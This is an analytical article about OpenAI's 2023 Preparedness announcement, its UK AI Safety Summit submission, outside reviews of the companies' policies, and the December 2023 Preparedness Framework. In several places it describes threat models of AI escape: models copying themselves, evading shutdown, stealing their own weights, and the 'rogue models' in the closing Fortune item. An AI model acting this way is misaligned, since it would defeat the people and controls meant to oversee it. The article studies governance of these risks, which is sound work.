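# OpenAI's "Frontier Risk and Preparedness" Announcement of October 2023 and the Preparedness Team

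## The announcement of October 2023 and what it promised

On 26 October 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, called Preparedness, in a short post titled "Frontier risk and preparedness". The team would study whether OpenAI's most capable future models could cause a catastrophe, and guard against that. The company also promised a written policy for developing such models and opened a prize contest for ideas about how people might misuse them. On the same day, it published a longer account of its safety work for the UK AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies planned for early November.

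The post matters mostly because it led to the Preparedness Framework, the policy it had promised. OpenAI published the framework that December, and it still shapes the company's releases. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model as the first to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

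### Terms and commitments already in place

OpenAI used "frontier models" to mean future models that would exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the term excluded GPT-4, its own best model. *Frontier AI regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a July paper with several OpenAI employees among its authors, instead defined frontier AI by danger, as highly capable general-purpose models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. A model that outdid all its predecessors but was still harmless would meet OpenAI's definition but not the paper's.

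OpenAI did not define catastrophic risk in the post. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), released in December, defined it as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. This definition includes human extinction but also covers far less severe harms. Nine days before the framework came out, Aleksander Madry, the head of the new team, used the term more loosely in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Madry, 2023), saying he had in mind anything "merely catastrophic, whatever catastrophic means for you".

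OpenAI presented the post as a follow-up to promises it had made in July, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. The government's summary is the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023); the full list of eight is in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies undertook to:

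- test new models through internal and external red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful results;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
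- study societal risks such as bias;
- build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then released. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and they agreed to no penalty for breaking them. Under the red-teaming commitment, they already had to examine biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. Persuasion was the only one of the four risks in OpenAI's October post that this commitment did not already cover.

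In the month before the announcement, ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, had also been urging developers to adopt a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that a developer with an RSP states in advance what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. A good RSP has five parts: limits (which test results would mean it is unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The developer must decide, as part of the response section, whether it is prepared to pause.

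As an exception, a developer might carry on in some scenarios if it thought that its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic acknowledged that the scheme would implicitly require it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Its board had to approve any change to the policy.

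### Three questions and a team to answer them

OpenAI organised its post around three questions. How dangerous are frontier systems when people misuse them, now and in the future? How can the company build a robust framework for monitoring, evaluating, predicting and protecting against their dangerous capabilities? If someone stole a frontier model's weights, how might malicious actors use them? Theft would remove most of the usual safeguards, because a thief could run the model outside the developer's monitoring and usage rules and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

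The company set up the Preparedness team to answer these questions, which the post left open. The team would tightly connect capability assessment, evaluations and internal red teaming for models ranging from those of the near future to those with "AGI-level capabilities" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). It would also "help track, evaluate, forecast and protect against" catastrophic risks.

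Forecasting is the least familiar item in that list. In his December talk, Madry argued that a company that suddenly discovers its model can do something very bad may be too late, because the harm may have begun and the model may have become worth stealing before anyone tightened security. He also said that anyone who declares that a risk is not real yet needs a very good basis for it, and admitted that the field did not have much science to offer.

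Madry placed his team between two others at OpenAI. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting the company's current products, and Superalignment dealt with bad AIs harming people. His team would focus on what he called "bad people doing bad things with AI" and how this would change over time.

Before taking the job, he studied how machine learning fails. He held a chair in computing at MIT and directed its Center for Deployable Machine Learning, according to the witness biography that the U.S. Congress (2023) published that March. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Starting a New Team to Reduce Risk From Future AI* (2023) noted that he was on leave from the university when OpenAI announced the team.

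His best-known work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model give the wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the problem as a contest in which an attacker searches for the small change to each training image that raises the model's error most, and the trainer then adjusts the model to reduce that worst-case error. Their best model for reading handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, but on a harder set of small colour photographs accuracy under attack was only 46%. Mądry told MIT News, in *Doing machine learning the right way*, that people often think such models are superhuman when they haven't solved the problem they were built for. That suspicion is useful for testing AI, which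 was his job until OpenAI reassigned him in 2024.

### The four categories of risk

OpenAI listed four risk categories without giving examples. Its December framework and the ARC Evals page on RSPs make it possible to identify a concrete harm in each.

OpenAI listed individualized persuasion first. Strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes human effort, such as a long doorstep conversation. A model could hold a conversation of that quality with every voter in a country at almost no cost, or talk an official into giving up secrets. In the most extreme case, OpenAI imagined content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

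In cybersecurity, OpenAI feared a model that could find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write working attacks without human help. Its example of a valuable attack was one that takes over an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. One person with a model that could do this to all software might break into military or industrial systems.

The third category is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, where the risk depends on expertise. ARC Evals thought that someone with enough biological training could probably already build a dangerous weapon, and that a future model might explain the laboratory protocols in detail to a would-be terrorist. In OpenAI's worst case, a model helps an expert create a new agent that is as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones and could kill millions.

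The last category was autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and keep running without human help. ARC Evals described a computer worm that spreads by deceiving people and exploiting software, grows to millions of copies and commits cybercrime on a scale no gang could manage. Even a few human helpers might make it impractical to shut down. Madry's formula about bad people fits this category least well because, although a terrorist group could release such a system on purpose, ARC Evals also allowed that a model might one day smuggle out its own weights.

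### What the promised policy was to contain

The post's most consequential promise was that Preparedness would develop and maintain a Risk-Informed Development Policy, or RDP. The policy would complement and extend OpenAI's existing safety work before and after a model's release. It would set out the company's approach to rigorous capability evaluations and monitoring, "a spectrum of protective actions", and a governance structure for accountability and oversight across the development process.

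The plan has recognisable counterparts to some of the five parts of an RSP, including evaluation, protections and accountability, but none to limits, the test results at which a developer would have to stop. Its spectrum of protective actions may have included a pause, since such a spectrum can run from closer monitoring of users to a halt in training, but OpenAI did not commit to pausing.

The post's promises come down to eight, each with the evidence that would show whether OpenAI kept it.

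| | What OpenAI promised | What would show that it did so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To build a Preparedness team under Madry | A team with a head and staff of its own |
| 2 | To have the team connect capability assessment, evaluations and internal red teaming, up to AGI-level models | Preparedness tests on each new frontier model |
| 3 | To have the team help track, evaluate, forecast and protect against risks in four categories | Tests, forecasts and safeguards for persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN and ARA |
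| 4 | To develop and maintain an RDP | A finished policy, with later revisions |
| 5 | To cover evaluations and monitoring in the RDP | Named tests and a routine for running them |
| 6 | To cover a spectrum of protective actions | Graded measures tied to levels of risk |
| 7 | To cover governance | Named people or bodies who decide, and others who check them |
| 8 | To run the AI Preparedness Challenge | $25,000 in API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models) for each of up to ten top entries, published ideas, and a search for recruits among the best entrants |

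Only the eighth promise includes numbers. A modest effort would satisfy some of the others, especially the third, because a team can "help" track a risk without doing much about it. OpenAI also did not expressly promise to publish the RDP or to let outsiders test its models under it, although it had already committed in July to use external red teams and to report on major new releases.

### What the post left out

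OpenAI gave no date for the policy, no threshold at which a risk would become unacceptable, and no budget. By contrast, the company had set the Superalignment team a four-year goal and planned to give it 20% of the computing power secured by June 2023, as OpenAI (2023) repeated in its submission to the summit.

The announcement also left the size of the team open. An OpenAI employee who advertised the vacancies on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, mentioned two early members besides Madry. The company was hiring research engineers and researchers on national security threats. The employee expected Preparedness to be the main team for evaluations, forecasting and assessment of catastrophic risk, and described the RDP as "our version of an RSP".

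That description surprised one commenter, who wrote that the central part of an RSP is a set of big commitments about scaling and deployment that depend on the results of risk assessments. Keeping those commitments, the commenter added, might mean that a company basically stops scaling for months or years. The commenter found it odd to leave such a document to one fairly focused team, and hoped that OpenAI would give the team the power to write a strong one. On a sister forum, another reader asked whether senior management would actually listen if Preparedness concluded that OpenAI should stop its AGI research, and later complained that nobody had answered.

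The real gap, which the forum commenters found, was that OpenAI did not say who would be able to stop a release, or on whose advice. It could have said so in October without any new science. The missing thresholds are easy to excuse, because testing models for catastrophic risks was very new, and ARC Evals itself was unsure that anyone could build tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. By December, Madry was telling his audience that the policy would include guidance on when to stop deploying or developing a model, and that the whole company had helped shape it. This partly addresses the first commenter's worry.

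The press mostly relayed the announcement, as The Decoder did. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Team Tasked With Stopping AI From Triggering Nuclear Armageddon*, complained that the company had not explained how it would do any of this. GZERO Media's *OpenAI vs. catastrophic AI* treated the launch as a signal to regulators that OpenAI was already regulating itself. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that he did not expect such efforts to deter governments from regulating, since the Biden administration was already turning the July commitments into legal obligations.

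## The submission to the UK AI Safety Summit and how it was judged

The British government, which was to host the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies under nine headings. OpenAI wrote its longer account of its safety work in response. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also published their policies, and Inflection was a late addition.

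### Nine headings and 42 practices

On 27 October, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what good policies might contain. It listed 42 practices under nine headings. Six of the headings matched the voluntary commitments of July, and the other three were responsible capability scaling, the prevention of misuse, and controls on training data. The government called the list a potential menu and said it was not recommending or requiring any particular combination. It had shown the document to the companies before publication, so the practices probably did not surprise them.

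The UK government counted a model as frontier AI if it matched or exceeded the most advanced models of the day. GPT-4 met this definition, although OpenAI's own use of the term excluded it. OpenAI therefore had test results to report as well as plans.

Responsible capability scaling was the government's version of an RSP. A company following it would assess a model's risks before building or releasing it, and set thresholds in advance for the risk it would not accept. It would commit to extra safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to pause if it reached one without those safeguards in place. The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested setting some of them low, so that a company would have to act before the danger was acute. Officials admitted that no set of tests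 was likely to catch every risk reliably, and advised companies to use expert forecasts and unexpected observations too.

OpenAI answered under all nine headings, though in much more detail under some than others.

| Heading | Practices on the government's list | Main points of OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | The RDP, still in preparation, and a joint safety board with Microsoft |
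| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Tests of GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 before release |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | System cards, which report a model's safety tests and known risks |
| Security controls | 8 | No distribution of its strongest models' weights beyond OpenAI and Microsoft; outside security audits |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | 3 | Rewards of $200 to $20,000 for security flaws; work on a confidential channel for AI companies to warn each other of dangerous capabilities |
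| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | A tool, still under internal evaluation, for recognising DALL-E 3 images |
| Research on risks | 4 | The Superalignment and Preparedness teams; a $1 million cybersecurity grant programme |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | Monitoring and investigation of abuse after release |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Filters against hate speech, adult content and spam; a way for websites to turn away OpenAI's crawler |

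### A policy without "scaling" in its name

On the RDP, OpenAI mostly repeated its post. It added that it would keep updating its assessment of how risky its current frontier models were, because the science of catastrophic risk was so young. It also said it had not called the policy a Responsible Scaling Policy because capability can increase dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms.

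Scale here means the resources that go into a model, above all computing power. Suppose a company promises to run new safety tests whenever it trains a model with ten times as much computing power as the last. If its researchers find a training method that produces the same jump in ability without more computing power, the promise doesn't require new tests. OpenAI said its own policy would apply to more capable models regardless of where the improvement came from.

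This is a good argument against a policy based only on computing power, but nobody in the discussion was defending one. ARC Evals defined RSPs by what a model can do. Anthropic had promised new tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The British heading was *capability* scaling. OpenAI had a fair objection to the name, but had not shown that its own policy, which it had yet to write, would work any differently.

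Quotations of this passage from 2023 give the name as "Risk-Informed Development Policy". An unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has the same sentences with "Preparedness Framework" instead. OpenAI must therefore have revised the page after publishing it, presumably once it had settled on the new name in December. Anyone who reads only the copy could wrongly conclude that the name already existed in October.

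The copy may differ from the original in other places too, and AGORA warns that the copy may omit footnotes and tables. The few passages that people quoted at the time match it apart from the name, but most of the text can't be checked this way. AGORA's copy of Microsoft's submission also differs from the original. The PDF refers to OpenAI's "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy" (Microsoft, 2023), but AGORA's copy has "Responsible Development Policy".

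### What testers had found in GPT-4

OpenAI's evidence about dangerous capabilities came mainly from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. For CBRN threats, testers tried to answer a set of questions with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to develop or obtain CBRN weapons. The main danger it saw was that GPT-4 could gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert.

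Testers checked whether DALL-E 3 could draw useful diagrams for the same purpose. They found minimal risk, partly because the images were inaccurate and partly because the model refused requests. An attacker would still need the materials.

In cybersecurity, outside experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the program was short enough for the model to read at once, but it was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It also struggled to pick targets for fraudulent emails, although it wrote convincing ones when the tester supplied background on the victim. OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse malicious requests and expanding its monitoring.

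The Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could replicate themselves. The models failed in preliminary experiments, and the centre concluded that GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to copy itself without help.

These were reasonable tests for early 2023, but some were small. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours directly testing whether GPT-4 might raise the risk of unintended conflict between countries, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). But she worked mostly with a version that lacked the safety training, which is the right way to find out what a model has learned.

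OpenAI reported no separate test of persuasion, the first of its four risk categories; the fraudulent emails came closest. It reported that GPT-4 could save a weapons researcher several hours, but did not say how many hours would have been too many. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

OpenAI claimed to have a body that could refuse a release, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). It ran the board jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor and the main outside user of its models. Each company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. OpenAI compared the board to an RSP because it concentrated on the most capable systems, relied heavily on adversarial testing and explicitly considered alignment (whether a model's aims match what people intend). GPT-4 was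 the first deployment to qualify for review, and OpenAI said it would use the lessons in designing the RDP.

The board had no say over training, so it could not stop OpenAI from building a dangerous model. Someone could steal such a model even if OpenAI never deployed it.

Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, well before any government asked for them. Staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, and the board reviewed that record. Microsoft then checked separately that the finished product had suitable safeguards. In describing the board, neither company gave the capability threshold, named the members or explained what would happen if one partner went ahead without approval.

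Later reporting suggests that Microsoft had already done so. In June 2024 the New York Times published the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to prevent a wider release.

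Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. His mention of a predecessor seems inconsistent with the submission, in which Microsoft traced the joint board's processes to 2021, though the companies may simply have renamed the group. In February 2023 Microsoft had also told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", which would not rule out a GPT-4 test two years later.

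Evidence against the denial has since accumulated. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in a book about OpenAI that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the test, according to a summary of her account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman also told them in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Windows Central also reported the India test, but it was relaying the Wall Street Journal, so it adds no independent support.

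In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to a summary in the Indian news outlet Madhyamam (*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, 2026), Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam added that Microsoft confirmed, after the investigation appeared, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If this secondhand report of the confirmation is right, what Shaw told the New York Times was false, and Kokotajlo's account was correct on the point Microsoft had disputed.

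This makes OpenAI's praise of the board in October 2023 look generous. OpenAI told the summit about valuable lessons from the GPT-4 review but did not mention India. If Microsoft did test GPT-4 there in 2022, ordinary users were talking to the first model that qualified for review before the board had approved it. A safety board that one partner can bypass without consequences is a poor template for the RDP, unless the lesson OpenAI drew was that the next body needed real power.

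### A score of 74%

By the time the summit opened, a group of 15 researchers in AI forecasting, regulation, alignment and security had scored the companies' answers against the government's list. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, presented the results with an open spreadsheet so that readers could try their own scores. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge hosted the results. For each of the 42 practices, a company received 2 points if its policy met the practice, 1 if it might and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score.

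| Company | Score | Approximate points out of 84 | Grade | Where it mainly lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Data controls, where it seemed to discuss only users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | No published scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Reliance on OpenAI's unfinished RDP |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | No published RDP |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Reporting and information sharing |
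| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security of model weights and prevention of misuse |

OpenAI's fourth place means little, because about one point separated it from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If one scorer had changed a "maybe" to a "yes", the three companies could have tied.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called OpenAI's safety research excellent, but marked the company down because it had not published the RDP or made clear whether the policy would set risk thresholds in advance, require additional safeguards at each one, or include preparations to pause. Microsoft also lost marks for pointing to the same document.

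It cannot explain OpenAI's whole shortfall, however, because the seven practices under responsible capability scaling were worth 14 points and OpenAI lost about 22. The reviewers thought OpenAI's security controls were slightly weaker than those of other labs. They also found that no company let outsiders examine its training data or had properly prepared to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case.

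The method has an obvious weakness because it counts every practice equally. Preparing to pause was worth 2 points, while the three practices for identifying AI-generated material were worth 6, so a company could make up for having no plan to pause by doing good work on watermarks. The government also had not presented its menu of practices as a test for scoring companies. Some practices were so broad that all six companies met them, such as conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers suggested tightening. The reviewers described their work as a rapid review and invited criticism.

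### Harsher judges, better rankings

Three other readers were harder on the companies but placed OpenAI higher. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI that is smarter than people. He ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, well ahead of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, in that order. He thought none of the policies was close to adequate, because all of them involved imposing huge and unnecessary risks on everyone else. He thought the government should have also asked for independent risk assessments, perhaps by panels of actuaries, and a plan for what to do if companies find dangers they cannot fix.

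Matthew Gray, who reviewed the policies with Soares and read them more closely, rated OpenAI and Anthropic about equal. He was impressed that OpenAI openly said its current methods of aligning AI would not work on systems much smarter than people. He put Google DeepMind third and well ahead of Microsoft, partly because he thought Microsoft had never mentioned biological risks. In fact, Microsoft had promised that outside testing of its most capable new models would cover biosecurity.

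Gray doubted, though, that anyone could learn much from the documents alone. One company offered up to $15,000 for a reported flaw and another up to $20,000, and he asked whether the difference mattered. He thought a serious assessment would have to look at the companies' track records.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Cambridge-hosted review underrated OpenAI, whose policies he considered clearly the second best. He liked that OpenAI focused its answer on catastrophe, and gave it credit for spending more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release. But he objected that the RDP passage committed OpenAI to nothing. It contained no numbers and did not specify which findings would lead to which actions, so he regarded it as a statement of principles and no substitute for a policy.

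These rankings differ from the review's mostly because they use different criteria. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues measured how much of the government's list each company's policy covered, so a company could do well with thorough answers on data centres and vulnerability reports. Soares, Gray and Mowshowitz considered whether a company took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and on that OpenAI stood out even though its main policy was unwritten. Their criterion is better for judging the October promises, but it depends more on the reader's trust in a company's sincerity. The review's method at least lowers any company's score for a missing threshold.

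The two camps were close on substance. Mowshowitz's complaint about the RDP was nearly the same as the reviewers' complaint about thresholds, safeguards and pauses. Soares and Gray both treated the order of the top two as provisional. Soares acknowledged that OpenAI might overtake Anthropic once it gave the RDP some substance, and Gray expected the order to depend mostly on how the RDP compared with Anthropic's policy.

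## The Preparedness Framework of December 2023 and the results of the challenge

OpenAI published the promised policy 53 days after announcing it, and for part of that time it wasn't clear who would run the company. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned within days (Business Insider, *OpenAI is giving its board veto powers over Sam Altman*, 2023). OpenAI then overhauled the board.

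### The policy takes shape

The RDP had been renamed the Preparedness Framework by 6 December, when Madry used the new name in a written statement to the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings between senators and outside experts. In the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he said the company was still developing the document, and listed five elements: tests to track each risk, a search for unknown risks, safety baselines, the Preparedness team's own research and reports, and an internal advisory body. ARA was now called "model autonomy". Madry told the senators that OpenAI would set thresholds that triggered changes to its security, development and deployment, but didn't mention that those changes might include a halt.

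In the talk published three days later, Madry spoke more openly about stopping and said his team was finishing the framework. The advisory body, by then called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), would include people from product and research as well as from the safety teams. An audience member objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees has an obvious selection bias. Madry answered that the SAG was there to organise the company's internal thinking, that outside advice could still reach it, and that he disliked groupthink. He also hoped to make some version of his team's monthly reports public. The framework included outside audits, but it did not give the SAG outside members or commit OpenAI to publishing the monthly reports.

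OpenAI released the 27-page document on 18 December and labelled it a beta. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases*, Madry said that he and his team had worked out the details over a couple of months, and that many of the procedures formalised what OpenAI was already doing. The team still had only four members, including Madry, who told Axios for *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* that he expected it to reach 15 to 20. He hoped other companies would do something similar and thought the framework could be a model for regulation.

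### How the beta worked

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk and rated each one Low, Medium, High or Critical. Low meant that the risk was not yet a significant problem. The other levels had these definitions, slightly simplified:

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example twice as fast, at key tasks | Builds attacks on well-defended systems without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack given only a goal |
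| CBRN | Helps experts create a known threat | Lets people with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Lets anyone create a known threat, lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering itself when connected to equipment |
| Persuasion | As persuasive as a typical op-ed or conversation | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Persuades almost anyone to act against their own interest |
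| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding on a small project | Does open-ended AI research tasks that are a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research with no human help |

Each model was to receive two scores in every category. For the pre-mitigation score, testers would look for the worst the model could do without safeguards. They would write prompts to draw out the dangerous ability and retrain a copy of the model to be good at the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, they would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. Safeguards might include training the model to refuse requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users.

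Three rules followed from the scores, and one category was enough to trigger any of them:

- If a model is High or worse before safeguards, OpenAI must harden its security against theft.
- If it is still High after safeguards, OpenAI can't deploy it.
- If it is still Critical after safeguards, OpenAI can't develop it further, except to make it safer.

The rules applied to forecasts as well as test results, so OpenAI was supposed to act before a model reached the risk level in question. If a model was rated Critical before safeguards, the company also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions.

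OpenAI planned to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Although OpenAI had objected to the word "scaling" in October, it now used effective compute as Anthropic did, with a twofold threshold instead of Anthropic's fourfold one. The non-profit SaferAI welcomed the lower threshold in its feedback to OpenAI, *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, citing research in which models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. Over such an increase, OpenAI's rule would guarantee two rounds of tests, compared with one under Anthropic's.

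### Who would decide

Every month the Preparedness team was to send a report to the SAG, the board and the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designated. The SAG would weigh the evidence, and its chair would send a recommendation to the leadership, which would make the decision. In an emergency the team could ask to fast-track this process.

The SAG could not block anything. The leadership appointed its members and chair in consultation with the board, and could make decisions without the SAG. Only the board could reverse the leadership's decisions. Business Insider called this power a veto, which is a little too strong, because a release didn't need the board's consent and would go ahead unless the directors stepped in.

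This was still a gain for the board. It could already fire the chief executive, but when it did so in November, Altman was reinstated within days. Now it could reverse a single decision instead. It would also receive the relevant documents without having to ask, so it would depend less on Altman's word than it had over the GPT-4 enhancements.

### From a cybersecurity rating to a halt

Suppose a new model can build attacks on well-defended systems without human help. It rates High before safeguards, so OpenAI may keep training it but must protect its weights better and can't release it until safeguards bring the score down to Medium.

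In one of OpenAI's two example scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting its models. When it redoes its forecasts with the new technique, it finds that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, once a model now in training is finished. The team includes this finding in its report and asks for the fast track.

The SAG and the chief executive accept the evidence. OpenAI then has to stop training and developing the model until it has safeguards that will hold the risk at High or below. It also has to secure the weights against every newly relevant kind of thief. The SAG consults other teams and draws up a list of safeguards, which the chief executive approves, and the board lets the decision stand. The Preparedness team keeps testing the model monthly, with and without the safeguards, and concludes that the safeguards are good enough. An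 outside auditor confirms this before OpenAI resumes the training that would take the model's underlying abilities to Critical. Even then, OpenAI couldn't release the model, because the framework doesn't allow deployment at High risk.

The forecast matters most here because it leads OpenAI to stop months before the danger arrives. But nobody disagrees in this scenario or in the other one, which concerns persuasion. The hard case for a safety policy is when the SAG thinks a model is too dangerous and the chief executive does not. Under the beta, the chief executive would prevail unless the board reversed him. The audit provision is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI said it was assuming it could find qualified and effective auditors and did not specify what would happen if it couldn't.

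### What the beta delivered

The beta covered everything that OpenAI had promised for the RDP, but the evaluations were the least developed part. OpenAI described sample tests, such as whether a model could buy server space, or whether biologists wrote better instructions for developing a dangerous agent with GPT and a search engine than with the search engine alone. But it put the letter X where the results would go and did not rate any real model. Its sample scorecard rated "unknown unknowns" as Low, though it is hard to see what anyone would measure to arrive at that rating.

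Of the three things the summit reviewers had found missing, OpenAI clearly supplied the thresholds. The UK government had wanted thresholds that different observers could agree on, but some of OpenAI's were too vague for that, and "country-wide change agent" is the worst example. OpenAI supplied about half of what was missing on safeguards, because it stated the score they had to achieve but only gave examples of possible safeguards.

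OpenAI now committed to pausing in defined circumstances, which it had avoided doing in October. It also planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test whether the organisation could withstand commercial pressure. However, it described pausing as a last resort and explained little about how it would carry out a long pause, except that it would focus on solving the safety problem.

### Praise, and thresholds that looked too high

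The first reactions were favorable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* (2023) on the day of publication that it was a good day for AI safety. Mowshowitz, who had dismissed the October passage on the RDP as a statement of principles, wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023) that the beta exceeded his expectations. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2024), the LessWrong writer Akash liked how concrete OpenAI was about the conditions for pausing and called the document much clearer than Anthropic's policy.

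Stein-Perlman mostly took back his praise a day later. He had concluded that the thresholds for High and Critical were far too high, and that a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category.

In cybersecurity, for example, a model met the first half of the definition of Critical only if it could break into *all* software. A model that could break into half of all software would rate only High, and OpenAI could keep developing it, unless it could also devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target by itself. Mowshowitz wanted to replace "all" with "a majority" or even "a substantial percentage".

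In biology, SaferAI thought it unacceptable that OpenAI could, with its existing security, train a model able to help an undergraduate make a bioweapon. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the beta framework required OpenAI to strengthen its security by the time a model reached High risk. But OpenAI's own security team would judge whether the protection was good enough, whereas Anthropic had specified which kinds of attackers its security should keep out.

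The threshold for autonomy worried Akash most. OpenAI defined deployment as release for external impact, so the limit on deployment did not seem to cover use inside the company. OpenAI could therefore use a model rated High in autonomy for its own AI research. Akash thought there was a substantial chance that this would lead to an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

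Mowshowitz also objected to counting safeguards at all once a model was Critical. He argued that a model that can hack any computer or talk anyone into anything is dangerous during training, before its safeguards are finished, so he wanted OpenAI to stop when a model was only at risk of reaching that level. Several safety experts later told Fortune that a hack by OpenAI's models appeared to show the models had already crossed the Critical level (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026).

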